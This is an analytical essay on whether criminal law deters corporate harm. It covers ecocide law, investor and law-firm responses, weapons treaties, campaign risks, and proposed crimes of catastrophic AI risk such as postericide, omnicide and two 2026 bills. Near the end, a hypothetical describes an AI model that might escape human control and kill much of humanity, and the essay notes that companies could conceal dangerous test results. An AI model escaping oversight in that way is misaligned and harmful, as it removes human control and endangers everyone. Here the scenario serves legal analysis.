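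In other respects the comparison is less encouraging. Almost everyone agrees that massacring civilians is wrong, but a mine brings jobs and taxes as well as damage. Social deterrence also seems to depend on outsiders with leverage. Lenders have leverage over a company that needs loans for a new project, as donors do over a government that needs aid, but not over a company that can pay for the project from its profits. Membership of the court mattered so much in Jo and Simmons's results that they provide little evidence about executives in the United States or China, which have not joined.

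### What investors, lawyers and companies have done

In October 2021 the International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN), led by investors responsible for $59 trillion of assets, called on governments to "collaborate internationally to criminalise ecocide". The call appeared in ICGN's *Statement of Shared Climate Change Responsibilities* (2021), which also made recommendations to investors and companies on matters such as emissions targets and executive pay. None of those recommendations mentioned ecocide, so an investor could support the statement in full without selling any shares in companies that destroy ecosystems.

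The network repeated its call in 2022, according to Stop Ecocide International's *ICGN reiterates call to governments*. The following year it went a little further and addressed company directors. A paper quoted in Stop Ecocide International's *Ecocide law is a "game-changer" for board directors, says investor network* advised them to follow legal developments on ecocide and suggested they "may wish to enhance their understanding" of the risks. The legal advice channel would begin this way, but the network asked directors only to pay attention. Its members include BlackRock, Vanguard and Chevron, Pablo Fajardo's opponent in Ecuador. Membership therefore reveals little about what a company thinks of ecocide law, and even less about how it invests or drills.

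Fewer investors have acted in their own names. The Ecocide Law Alliance, a foundation that supports the ICC crime, has argued that responsible companies must now compete with careless ones on unfair terms. Its brief, *How ecocide law would support responsible investments* (2023), accompanied an invitation for investors to back the law publicly. The page for this effort on a platform for responsible investors, PRI's *Sign-on to support introducing an international Ecocide Law legislation*, showed eight members.

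Businesses that endorse the law tend to be those at no risk of prosecution under it. Stop Ecocide International's *Ecocide law* quotes the heads of a craft brewery, a food-sharing app and a maker of shopping trolleys, among others, but no major oil, mining or palm oil company. The endorsements may help persuade governments that the law is compatible with business, but they are not evidence that it deters companies, because these companies were not going to commit ecocide.

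Lawyers have probably responded the most. Stop Ecocide International's *Ecocide law for legal advisors to business* lists ten public notes by four large firms, including Linklaters and Clifford Chance. Judging by their titles, seven are about Belgium's law, the EU directive or the Council of Europe convention, and only one is about the panel's definition for the ICC. Lawyers seem to pay most attention to rules that already bind their clients or soon could. Debevoise's *ESG Weekly Update* (2024) reported Vanuatu's proposal within weeks, but as a news item that linked to Stop Ecocide's press release and noted that there was no time limit for considering the proposal. Public notes also advertise a firm's expertise, and the advice its lawyers give a mining company in private could be more or less alarming.

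There is no known case of a company cancelling or redesigning a project because of ecocide law, or of a bank or insurer changing its terms for that reason. Some effects would be hard to see, since an executive who rejects a dangerous plan is unlikely to announce it. Belgium's law has also been in force for only three months. But Mackintosh and her co-authors wrote more than five years ago that they expected companies to respond to the mere prospect of a law. By now one might expect at least a few companies to have listed ecocide as a risk in their annual reports, or a bank to have cited it when refusing a loan.

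Researchers could test the claim fairly easily. If investors thought the ICC crime would hurt destructive companies, shares in the most exposed ones should have dipped when Belgium's parliament approved its law in February 2024, or when Vanuatu submitted its proposal that September. Economists could check this with the methods Karpoff and colleagues used. They could also compare how companies in Belgium and the Netherlands manage their riskiest projects before and after September 2026, although Belgium's narrow offence may not cover enough of these projects to give a clear answer.

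## Have weapons bans changed companies when the main producing countries stayed out?

Ecocide law is too new to show much about how companies respond to it, but campaigners have been winning bans on weapons for almost thirty years. States adopted treaties against landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017, and campaigners now want one against autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China have not joined any of the three treaties. An international crime of creating catastrophic AI risk would probably also start without the countries where the leading developers work.

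A state that joins one of these treaties promises not to use, make, acquire or transfer the weapon, or help anyone else do so. A manufacturer in a country that stays out can legally keep making the weapon. If such manufacturers stopped anyway, this would suggest that a ban can influence companies it does not bind.

### Why Textron stopped making cluster bombs

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode on impact and can kill people years later, as landmines do. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 124 members of the convention banning these weapons, apparently including some countries that have signed but not ratified it. Members have largely complied. In September 2024, Common Dreams (2024) reported no confirmed case of a member using, producing or transferring the weapons since the convention's adoption. One grey area is that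 the United States had sent Ukraine cluster munitions from an American base in Germany, which is a member.

Some countries also outlawed investment in producers. Belgium did so in 2007, before the convention existed, and about ten others followed, including the Netherlands, Switzerland and New Zealand. These laws could not force American pension funds to sell their shares, so campaigners tried persuasion. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, spent years urging banks and investors to drop manufacturers such as Textron, the American conglomerate that owns Cessna and Bell helicopters.

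Textron is probably the clearest case of a company giving up a banned weapon in a country that had rejected the ban. It made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a cluster bomb that the convention bans, and announced on 30 August 2016 that it would stop. Abramson and Jensen's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* described the weapon as the last cluster munition manufactured in the United States. PAX called the decision "wonderful news".

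Textron gave a commercial explanation. It told the American financial regulator that orders had fallen, that sales had relied on foreign customers, and that each sale needed approval from both the executive branch and Congress, which the "current political environment" had made difficult to get. It did not concede that the weapon was wrong, and its spokesman called the bomb "smart, reliable" and fully compliant with American law, according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production*. These statements are weak evidence that stigma did not influence the decision, because a company has little to gain from admitting that critics shamed it into acting.

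The timing of Textron's decision to stop producing cluster bombs is more informative. The company kept selling them for eight years after states adopted the convention, despite the investor campaign. On 27 May 2016, the US government suspended transfers of the weapon to Saudi Arabia. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* recounts that human rights researchers had found that the Saudi-led coalition was using it in Yemen. Textron announced its decision three months after the suspension, though it continued deliveries throughout 2017.

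Export policy therefore probably explains when Textron stopped, and falling orders explain why it did not wait for a government more willing to allow exports. Stigma may have contributed to both. About a hundred countries had promised under the convention not to buy cluster munitions, which closed much of the market, and the convention may also have made the US government more sensitive to reports from Yemen. Little evidence suggests that investors forced the decision. The bomb was also a small part of Textron's business, so giving it up cost the company far less than giving up its main product would have.

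Demand has since returned. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but The National (2026) reported that production has resumed under a three-year contract with the United States. According to Mines Action Canada's summary, the *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, an annual survey by campaigners, identifies 18 countries that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. None has joined the treaty banning them. The survey found new production in nine of the 18, including China, India and Russia, and signs that the United States intends to resume production. The State Department told Congress in August 2026 about a planned transfer of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International (2026).

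The Pentagon had to go abroad for the weapon in the Israeli contract because no American company was making it, which campaigners could find somewhat encouraging. But if stigma only moves an order to another country, it does not protect anyone from the bomblets.

### Who pays for nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021. More than half of the world's countries have signed or joined it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has. The campaigners behind it, PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), have asked banks and pension funds to treat nuclear weapons as they treat cluster munitions.

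ICAN and PAX's *Moving away from mass destruction* (2023) counted 109 financial institutions that restricted investment in nuclear weapons producers, 55 of them comprehensively. The *Exclusion list* (2026) of Nordea, a large Nordic bank, bars investment in Airbus and even Adecco, a staffing company, for involvement in nuclear weapons.

The number of financiers also fell for a while. An ICAN announcement, republished by the local disarmament group Salisbury CND, reported 260 institutions with significant ties to producers, about a quarter fewer than when the treaty came into force. But the next count, in *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), was 301. If the earlier figures are right, about half of the decline has since reversed.

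The number of institutions matters less than the amount of money they provide. Muñoz and Snyder compared the results of four successive analyses, in billions of dollars:

| Type of finance | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 454 | 471 | 508 | 697 |
| Bonds held | 7 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Loans | 180 | 222 | 205 | 208 |
| Underwriting (arranging sales of new shares or bonds) | 105 | 55 | 65 | 92 |

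Shareholdings grew by $243 billion, or more than half, but the companies did not necessarily receive that money. A holding gains value whenever the share price rises, and a company gets nothing when one investor sells its shares to another. Loans and underwriting are a better guide to the money that reached producers, and together they rose by about 5% between 2022 and 2025. The figures are imperfect, because the list of companies changed slightly and the totals cover Boeing's airliners as well as its missiles, but they show no sign that producers ran short of capital.

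Producers lost some shareholders, but other investors took their place. Exclusion would hurt a company only if so many investors refused to hold its shares and bonds that the rest could demand better terms. That is a long way off, since the ten largest investors, led by Vanguard and BlackRock, hold 67% of the total. Having to offer better terms might not matter much to a producer anyway. An extra tenth of a percentage point on a $1 billion bond would cost it $1 million a year, whereas Honeywell alone has nuclear weapons contracts potentially worth at least $75 billion. Nobody seems to have measured whether producers' borrowing costs have risen, so a small effect is possible.

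Only three of the 301 financiers come from countries that have joined the treaty, and all three are South African. Most of the world's largest banks and fund managers are in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, so the number would probably be low even if the treaty had no effect on banks in member countries.

Some investors are now loosening their rules. The Danish pension fund PFA used to exclude nuclear weapons comprehensively. Citing rising global tensions, it changed its policy to allow investment in companies such as Airbus and BAE Systems. The Swedish bank SEB now accepts nuclear weapons companies headquartered in NATO countries. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical guidelines of the state pension fund, long a model for other investors, while a commission reviews them.

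The European Commission also disappointed the campaigners in December 2025, when it narrowed the list of weapons that its sustainable finance rules treat as unacceptable to landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. It explicitly left out nuclear weapons, although twelve European financial institutions had asked for a broader definition earlier that year. Cluster munitions stayed on the list even though two EU members, Poland and Romania, are producing them. Restrictions on investment seem more likely to last when most European governments have accepted the underlying weapons ban than when most of them reject it.

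### Leaving when a neighbour looks dangerous

Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension.

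The five countries that left all border Russia, which never joined either treaty and has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since 2022. Their governments argued that they could not safely give up weapons that Russia was free to use against them. This fits poorly with Finnemore and Sikkink's idea that states eventually stop arguing about a norm. Finland and its neighbours had followed the landmine ban for more than a decade, but began arguing about it again once they felt threatened. A government that feared losing an AI race could reason the same way.

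The withdrawals do not show that the bans were worthless. The five governments went through a public legal procedure and accepted the criticism instead of quietly stockpiling mines, so they evidently thought the treaties still bound them. The great majority of members have stayed, but most of them do not border Russia, and Ireland gives up very little by keeping a promise not to use cluster munitions. Countries were also joining more slowly, according to a review paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026).

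Because Finland has withdrawn from the landmine ban, a Finnish manufacturer that could not legally make landmines in 2025 can now do so if the government wants them.

### Thirteen years of talks about killer robots

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that launched publicly in 2013, wants a treaty to ban some of them and regulate the rest. It started before the weapons became common, so of the four campaigns it is the most similar to one for criminalising the creation of catastrophic AI risk.

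Governments took up the subject in November 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its 128 members, including the United States and Russia, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Progress has mostly been small changes in wording. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the group, drafted a text and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. On 5 September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

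The members met in Geneva that November to decide the next step. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the campaign's count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. The experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The conference's president explained in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

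The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The campaign called the mandate "watered-down", and the Red Cross regretted that it gave no clear instruction to negotiate binding rules (ICRC 2026). The critics have the better case. The experts may now write a whole instrument instead of its elements, but the new mandate, like the 2023 one, leaves open whether the rules will be binding. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross also asked for specific bans and restrictions by 2026 (Al-Monitor 2026), and there are none.

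Opponents of landmines and cluster munitions met the same deadlock in the same forum and left it. Canada hosted separate talks on landmines, and Norway hosted them on cluster munitions. The governments that took part wrote strong treaties without the main producing countries. Campaigners on autonomous weapons have so far stayed in the original forum, where the producing countries have used their veto. The ICC's procedure falls between these two approaches, because a powerful member cannot veto a new crime but can refuse to accept it.

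Companies have no new rules to follow in the meantime, and several countries are already developing and using autonomous weapons. Public pressure has changed some corporate policies, though not always for long. After thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025.

### Banning a weapon and punishing a person

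In each of these cases, companies depended on what governments were willing to buy or license. Governments are almost the only lawful customers for bombs and missiles, so a treaty can hurt a manufacturer by persuading governments to stop ordering. Textron lost sales this way, while the makers of nuclear weapons kept theirs. Ecocide law would not take away a company's customers. A mining company, for example, sells copper to thousands of businesses that have made no commitments under the Rome Statute. AI companies also sell mostly to businesses and the public.

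Weapons are also easier to identify than crimes of risk. A bank can find out whether a company makes cluster bombs and put it on a list. The bank would struggle to list the companies likely to commit ecocide, because outsiders may not learn how dangerous a dam is, for example, or what its owners know, until it fails.

The weapons treaties require members to prosecute people who break the ban on their territory or under their control, so a Belgian executive who made cluster bombs could go to prison. An American executive at Textron's factory in the United States did not face that risk. An ICC crime could be stronger than a weapons ban in this respect, because it could reach some executives from non-member countries, unless the United States gets the amendment it is demanding. The weapons bans provide little evidence about whether this would frighten executives. They show the effects of stigma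 and lost orders, but hardly test the personal liability that ecocide campaigners rely on most.

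## What harm can a criminalisation campaign do to its own cause?

Several scholars who want stronger protection for nature think an ecocide law that fails to deter companies could still do harm. They worry that prosecutors might use it against the wrong people, or that companies might use it to make ordinary destruction look respectable. Nobody can test most of these fears yet, because no international court has tried anyone for ecocide, but the ICC's record and the history of older environmental crimes offer some clues.

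### Who would end up in the dock

Hamilton thinks the defendant in an ecocide trial is more likely to be somebody with little power than the oil executive campaigners tend to picture. International prosecutors can pursue only a fraction of the crimes they hear about, and the ICC issued 56 arrest warrants in its first 22 years. Prosecutors also need governments to supply evidence and make arrests, so they have tended to go after people without powerful protectors. For most of the court's first two decades, its defendants were African officials, rebel leaders and warlords.

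Hamilton imagines a trial of cocoa farmers in Ghana or Ivory Coast over the loss of thousands of acres of tropical forest. The judges might hear in detail what the farmers did and never discuss the demand for chocolate in rich countries. She also suspects that prosecutors would favour cases about damage to beautiful places over ugly ones that matter just as much.

This criticism has more evidence behind it than most. The court's early record is a matter of fact, and conservation has often hurt the people who live closest to nature. Hamilton cites a UN report on Indigenous people whom authorities forced out of areas in or near World Heritage sites in countries including Thailand, Kenya and Nepal. But none of this involved ecocide charges, and the court has since issued warrants for leaders outside Africa, including Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu. Hamilton also quotes Mackintosh, who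 hopes that ecocide cases would help the court answer the charge that it unfairly targets Africa.

The panel's definition also gives small farmers some protection. A farmer who clears a few acres does not cause severe and widespread damage alone, and a prosecutor would have to prove that he knew such damage was likely. Hamilton's other example, a Congolese warlord on trial for illegal logging, is more realistic. The greater danger to poor people may come from national courts, which would hear most ecocide cases. A government that wanted herders out of a forest could accuse them of ecocide. No such case is known, but the newest laws have not led to any known prosecutions.

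Hamilton still thinks the crime's message could justify the campaign if states rewrote the test for wanton acts, which weighs damage to nature against benefits to people. Suppose a developer lawfully fells a rainforest for a housing project that lifts three million people out of poverty. Under the panel's test, a court would weigh the damage to the forest against the benefit to those three million. Under Hamilton's, it would also count the harm to everyone who depended on the forest, which should make judges ask which people gain and which lose. She concedes that both tests could produce the same verdicts, but she believes hers would better express how people depend on nature.

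Gillett (2025), a former prosecutor in The Hague, replies in *'Human, all too human'* that people need nature but nature does not need people. He would protect Indigenous groups through existing crimes such as persecution and forcible displacement, and keep ecocide for nature itself. That is a reasonable view of what the crime should express. He also argues that Hamilton's test would protect nature less, by making convictions depend on human suffering. This seems wrong, because her test adds to the harm side of the balance, so more acts would count as ecocide. Few people will ever read the test, and neither Gillett nor Hamilton offers evidence that the public would notice the difference.

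### Making ordinary mines look acceptable

*The 'imbroglio' of ecocide* (Cusato and Jones, 2023) argues that even a fair prosecutor would do harm. Most damage to nature comes from business that is legal and routine. Criminal lawyers look for an individual who knowingly did something extreme. If the court punishes a handful of such people, everyone else can carry on as before, and their business looks more legitimate because it is not a crime. Cusato and Jones see a precedent in the human rights standards that companies adopt, which they think occasionally curb the worst abuses but also give companies a language for claiming to be ethical.

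Their best example is deep-sea mining, which Stop Ecocide cites as a reason to create the crime. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has been negotiating a code that would permit it. Mining under such a code would be lawful, so a prosecutor would have to prove that it was wanton. Mining companies would answer that the world needs the metals for electric car batteries. A criminal judge would then have to weigh the need for batteries against the loss of species that scientists have barely studied. An acquittal would give the industry a court's endorsement, which would be more persuasive than advertising.

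Cusato and Jones also regret how technical the subject has become. The American biologist Arthur Galston, who seems to have been the first to use the word "ecocide", used it in 1970 to condemn his government's use of herbicides in Vietnam. Falk's legal proposals three years later were openly part of the opposition to that war. Today's lawyers argue about mental elements and the meaning of "wanton", and they seldom discuss who profits from the destruction or which former colonies suffer it.

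Cusato and Jones overstate one part of their argument. They contend that words like "severe", "widespread" and "long-term" single out sensational disasters and miss "slow violence", Rob Nixon's term for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight. But slow damage is often long-term, and Vanuatu's draft Elements of Crimes cover damage that accumulates through repeated conduct. The complaint applies better to the campaign's pictures than to its definition of ecocide.

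Supporters usually reply that ecocide law is only one tool. Maddrick calls it a "backstop" that would supplement existing law, and Killean writes in *Could criminalising ecocide increase accountability for environmental harm in conflicts* that it would help but is no panacea. Cusato and Jones anticipate this reply and argue that the people who make it often insist that the court deals in law and not politics, when every decision about what to punish is political. This may be true, but it does not defeat the reply, because an environmentalist can support an ecocide law and also campaign to stop deep-sea mining altogether. Vanuatu, for example, sponsored the proposal to make ecocide a crime while it was pursuing its climate case at the International Court of Justice.

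The criticism rests on theory and analogy. Cusato and Jones give no example of a company defending its ordinary business on the grounds that it is not ecocide, or of a government dropping a regulation because it had criminalised the worst cases.

### Too small for climate change

Many campaigners see climate change as the gravest threat to nature, but criminal courts are badly suited to dealing with it. A prosecutor can easily connect an executive who orders the felling of a forest with the missing trees, but would find it much harder to connect an oil executive with a drought. Even if a company's products account for 1% of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air, the company did not necessarily cause 1% of the drought, because the climate does not respond in strict proportion to emissions, and droughts also depend on local forests, farming and chance.

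Prosecutors would therefore have to choose between local cases that they might win and climate cases that they would probably lose. Local cases would disappoint people who had expected the law to address a planetary emergency. According to Hamilton, the public readily associates ecocide with trials of companies such as Shell and BP, which the ICC has no power to try. She adds that some of the lawyers who champion the crime do not expect prosecutions to do much about the climate soon. Participants at the UCLA workshop had warned that a crime that did nothing about climate change might also lose the support of small island states.

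Gillett replies that judges may not have to determine each polluter's exact share of emissions. He cites the European Court of Human Rights' ruling against Switzerland over its climate policy. The panel's definition of ecocide as an endangerment offence would also help a prosecutor. But the Swiss case was about a government's duties, so the judges did not need the proof of individual guilt that a criminal conviction requires.

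It is well established that climate damage is hard to trace to one person, but the claim that this would make the court irrelevant is only a prediction, and a rather pessimistic one. A law that stopped people from poisoning rivers would be worth having even if it did nothing for the climate. How disappointed people are will depend largely on what campaigners promise.

### What a movement gives up to be let in

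Gillett supports an ecocide crime at the ICC but worries about what the movement will lose in pursuing it. Sociologists call it co-optation when an institution absorbs people who want to change it. Philip Selznick's classic 1949 study showed how the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency, used co-optation to complete an electricity project in a region where many farmers distrusted the government.

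Gillett distinguishes "assimilative" co-optation, in which a movement gains access to an institution but compromises so much that it no longer serves its original purpose, from "strategic" co-optation, in which both sides get something they need. At a minimum, the ecocide movement needs a crime that protects nature whether or not people suffer, and the court needs that crime not to weaken its ability to prosecute the others. The court might also gain some public support, and the movement some legal authority.

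He judges how far the process has gone with a four-stage model by Coy and Hedeen:

| Stage | What happens | Gillett's view of ecocide |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The institution begins to deal with the movement. | Complete, since states have formally proposed the crime |
| Language | The movement's ideas take on the institution's vocabulary. | Largely complete, and partly the movement's own doing |
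| Assimilation | The institution draws in the movement's members. | Under way, as experts who favour human-centred definitions join the talks |
| Regulation | New rules fix the result. | Not yet reached |

There is still time to change the text. Gillett would list the forbidden acts, add a general category for unforeseen ones, and remove the open-ended weighing of harm against benefits.

The best reply is Voigt's point that a purely nature-centred crime might never be adopted. The panel's text also seems to pass Gillett's own minimum test, because a person can commit ecocide under it without harming anyone. The movement has given up something important but kept much of what Gillett wants.

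History supports Gillett's general worry that a crime can shrink as states and their lawyers negotiate it. When the International Law Commission reduced its environmental crime to a war crime in 1996, Christian Tomuschat, who was involved, wrote that the final text was so "emasculated" that its conditions would almost never be met. Belgium's offence is also much narrower than the panel's. Gillett's greatest fear, though, is that the crime will be reshaped around human interests, and in both cases the drafters instead mainly made its conditions harder to meet.

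The movement's unsettled disagreements may also cause it trouble later. Hamilton argues that Indigenous communities, farmers and businesses can all support ecocide law because it is unclear exactly what the law would punish. They would have to find out in the first real case. The differences are large. One proposal that Gillett reviews lets economic benefits outweigh severe damage, while another would convict people regardless of what they knew or intended. Supporters might leave once a prosecutor had to choose, but that is only a guess. Most broad coalitions contain such differences, and a campaign that tried to resolve all of them first would probably never find a sponsor.

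### Effort that could have gone elsewhere

Lobbying for a new crime leaves campaigners less time to push for pollution limits or inspections. This loss would be serious if regulation works better than criminalisation, as the research on corporate crime gives some reason to think.

However, the campaign's small budget would not pay for many environmental inspectors. Some of its donors and volunteers might not have supported regulatory work anyway, because a campaign for better water permits is much less exciting than one for a new international crime. Lentz also reports that 59 states have said they are open to adding an environmental crime to the planned convention on crimes against humanity. He thinks such initiatives complement the ecocide proposal rather than compete with it. Nobody has measured what the campaign's supporters would otherwise have done, so the claim that it diverts effort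 is mostly a matter of judgement.

The evidence is firmer that the ICC has little capacity to spare. In May 2026 Lentz counted 33 people wanted by the court whom states had not handed over. By September 2025 it had 38 public cases, arising from 16 situations in places as different as Libya and the Philippines. Its members approved a budget of just under €200 million for 2026 and asked it to propose increases only if they were "demonstrably necessary". If states added ecocide without giving the court more money and cooperation, its investigators would have to either spend less time on crimes such as massacres or leave ecocide uninvestigated. Lentz therefore thinks states should add the crime only if they also give the court the support to prosecute it.

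### Everything below the line

A high threshold can make whatever falls below it look permitted. The panel had this danger in mind when it decided not to list forbidden acts, but any definition has to exclude some acts. Killean observes that the panel's test "implicitly accepts" some severe harm if the benefits are large enough. Hamilton quotes Mackintosh acknowledging that some acts "which should not go ahead" would still fall short of the crime. A mining company could pay lawyers to certify that its project is not ecocide and show their opinion to the minister who decides on the permit. An AI developer could do much the same with a law against catastrophic risk.

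A law against ecocide could seem to permit environmental damage that falls short of it. The law against murder does not seem to permit assault, but that is because another law forbids assault and the police enforce it. The risk is therefore smaller in a country with strong environmental regulation than in one where ecocide would be the only environmental law that companies took seriously. There is no evidence either way yet, because hardly any country recognises ecocide as a crime, so companies have had little reason to point out that they are not committing it.

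### A crime that nobody uses

States might also adopt the crime but never enforce it. Lentz warns that this would be "a purely symbolic success" and a problem for a court whose job is to end impunity. Executives might conclude that governments condemn the destruction of nature in the strongest terms but do not intend to stop it.

A crime of ecocide would quite likely go unused, judging by the history Gillett recounts. He identifies at least two German generals who faced charges involving environmental destruction after the Second World War. One, Lothar Rendulic, was acquitted because he might not have appreciated how severe the harm was. The other, Alfred Jodl, was convicted partly for the army's scorched-earth tactics in Norway. The international trials that began in the 1990s produced virtually no such cases. A special court in Colombia has recently brought a few, but the ICC has never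 charged anyone with the environmental war crime in its own statute.

It is less clear that a law hurts its cause by going unused. The war crime of environmental damage has gone unused, but this has not discredited the idea of punishing environmental destruction, and campaigners cite the crime's narrowness as an argument for a better law. States adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, and no international court convicted anyone of genocide until 1998, yet the word kept its force. The ecocide laws of the former Soviet republics are a less encouraging precedent, because they were in criminal codes for decades and did little to spread the norm.

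A failed prosecution could harm the cause more than no prosecution would. Gillett quotes a warning that a vaguely worded crime could leave people doubting "whether the accused deserved such harsh punishment" and give judges a reason to avoid applying it. If judges acquitted the first mining executive to stand trial, every company with a similar mine could cite the judgment.

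## Which AI risk crimes have been proposed?

No known law makes it a crime to create a catastrophic AI risk, but scholars and legislators have proposed at least four crimes that would cover some ways of doing so. Two are international crimes that are not limited to AI: postericide, which is intentional or reckless conduct that could bring humanity close to extinction, and omnicide, which is the intentional destruction of humanity. The other two appear in bills that legislators introduced in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the one in the United States. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the one for Britain.

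| Proposal | What it punishes | Mental state | Must harm occur? | Penalty | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecocide (2021 definition) | Unlawful or wanton acts likely to do severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment | Knowledge that the damage is substantially likely | No | Up to 30 years, or life | ICC |
| Postericide | Conduct that could bring humanity close to extinction | Intention or recklessness | No | Left open | An international criminal court |
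| Omnicide | Destroying humanity | Intention | Left open, though no court would survive the completed crime | Left open | Left open, under a new convention |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Building or deploying superintelligence, or a system with a "precursor" trait | Intention or recklessness | No | Up to 20 years; dissolution for companies | US federal courts |
| ControlAI's draft bill | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; automating AI research | Intention; for development, recklessness is enough | No | Up to life; for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater | UK courts |

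Like ecocide, postericide and the offences in the two bills are endangerment offences. They differ mainly in how a prosecutor would prove the danger. Judges in a postericide trial would have to decide how dangerous the defendant's conduct was, while a court applying the bills would mostly have to decide whether the defendant had built a forbidden kind of system.

### Endangering humanity as an international crime

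McKinnon (2017) defined postericide in *Endangering Humanity* as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She is a political theorist, and the article is a moral argument for the crime, not a draft statute.

McKinnon defines near extinction by the presence of an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe everyone out if it kept going. A small population is not enough, since our ancestors once numbered a few thousand without being about to die out. A person commits postericide through conduct of a kind that starts such a process or makes an existing one worse. In the first of McKinnon's two climate examples, an American president who thinks global warming is a hoax leaves the Paris Agreement, and China follows. In the second, an oil company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and then goes bankrupt,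 so the spraying stops and temperatures rise sharply. She lists AI among the other possible sources of catastrophe but does not work through an AI example.

McKinnon's argument relies on human security, meaning dependable access to safety, food and other basic goods. An extinction mechanism would destroy this security for everyone, including people not yet born, even if it stopped before it killed the last person. Some philosophers argue that extinction is uniquely bad because it would prevent all future lives and discoveries, or because much of what people do now would lose its point if nobody came after them. McKinnon accepts that some of these arguments may be right but thinks they are of little use here, since international criminal law does not exist to protect the progress of knowledge.

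McKinnon then asks whether international criminal law should cover this kind of harm, and considers two theories of what that law is for. On one theory, it protects basic human rights when states violate them or fail to protect them. The philosopher Larry May's version creates a problem for her, because he thinks the victims must normally be attacked as members of some group smaller than humanity, and someone who endangers everyone doesn't single out such a group. McKinnon replies that May has no good reason to count only such attacks. She prefers the version by Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, who require only that the violations be widespread or systematic.

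The other theory, which McKinnon takes from Antony Duff, treats a criminal trial as a way of making wrongdoers answer to their community. For the gravest crimes that community is humanity, and she includes future people in it.

This argument seems right. If the law condemns an attack on a few thousand people, it is hard to see why it should not also condemn reckless conduct that endangers billions. But the argument shows only that postericide would suit the law's purposes. McKinnon leaves open how severe the punishment should be, which excuses would count, and how to hold particular people responsible for a company's conduct. She also gives two strategic reasons to hesitate. Adding the crime might further weaken a fragile body of law, and it might lead the people creating the danger to hide it, which could make the danger worse. Concealment is especially worrying for AI, because outsiders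 often learn about dangerous behaviour only when a company reports its own tests.

McKinnon's account also fits AI less well than it fits climate change. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue that doesn't require a precise probability of extinction. It applies when the possible loss is massive, preventing it would not cost too much, and its likelihood passes a minimum level. To pass that level, the mechanism must be well understood and the conditions for it must be building up. Carbon dioxide meets this test easily. McKinnon put AI in a separate category of technological dangers supported by much less evidence and theory. Researchers know far more about AI's dangers than they did in 2017, but a defendant could still find respectable experts to testify that AI will not cause human extinction.

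Catriona McKinnon thought in 2017 that international criminal law had no precedent for an endangerment offence, but the ecocide panel later cited two. If states adopt ecocide with its endangerment element intact, supporters of postericide will have a much closer precedent than either of those.

### Why intent would miss the reckless developer

Supporters of an omnicide convention consider omnicide distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity. It differs from genocide because someone who wants to kill everybody is not targeting a particular group. They think a convention is urgent because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are improving so quickly that many governments and private groups could become able to destroy humanity on their own.

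That may be a real gap in the law, but people who fear AI companies worry most about a different one. For example, an AI company's safety team might tell its chief executive that there is a one-in-ten chance the next model will escape human control and kill most of the world's population. She might go ahead anyway because she hopes the model will cure diseases and believes a less careful rival will build it if she doesn't.

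The developer has not committed omnicide, or even attempted it, because she does not want anyone to die. She would not be guilty under the ICC's default rule either, because it requires near certainty and she thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing terrible will happen. An intent requirement would cover a doomsday cult that used AI to design a plague, but not a developer who risked as many lives for a good cause.

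Drafters could add a lesser offence for people who knowingly run a high risk of destroying humanity, much as manslaughter is a lesser crime than murder. This offence would be close to postericide. Nuclear-armed states might resist either crime, since they have never agreed to make a nuclear first strike a specific international crime.

Postericide would probably apply to the chief executive, who knew about the danger and went ahead. But McKinnon describes reckless people as conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible, and the executive might have a defence because she may sincerely believe that the rival justifies hers. The outcome would depend largely on which excuses the law allowed, and McKinnon has not worked these out. If judges accepted her excuse, almost any company in a race could use it.

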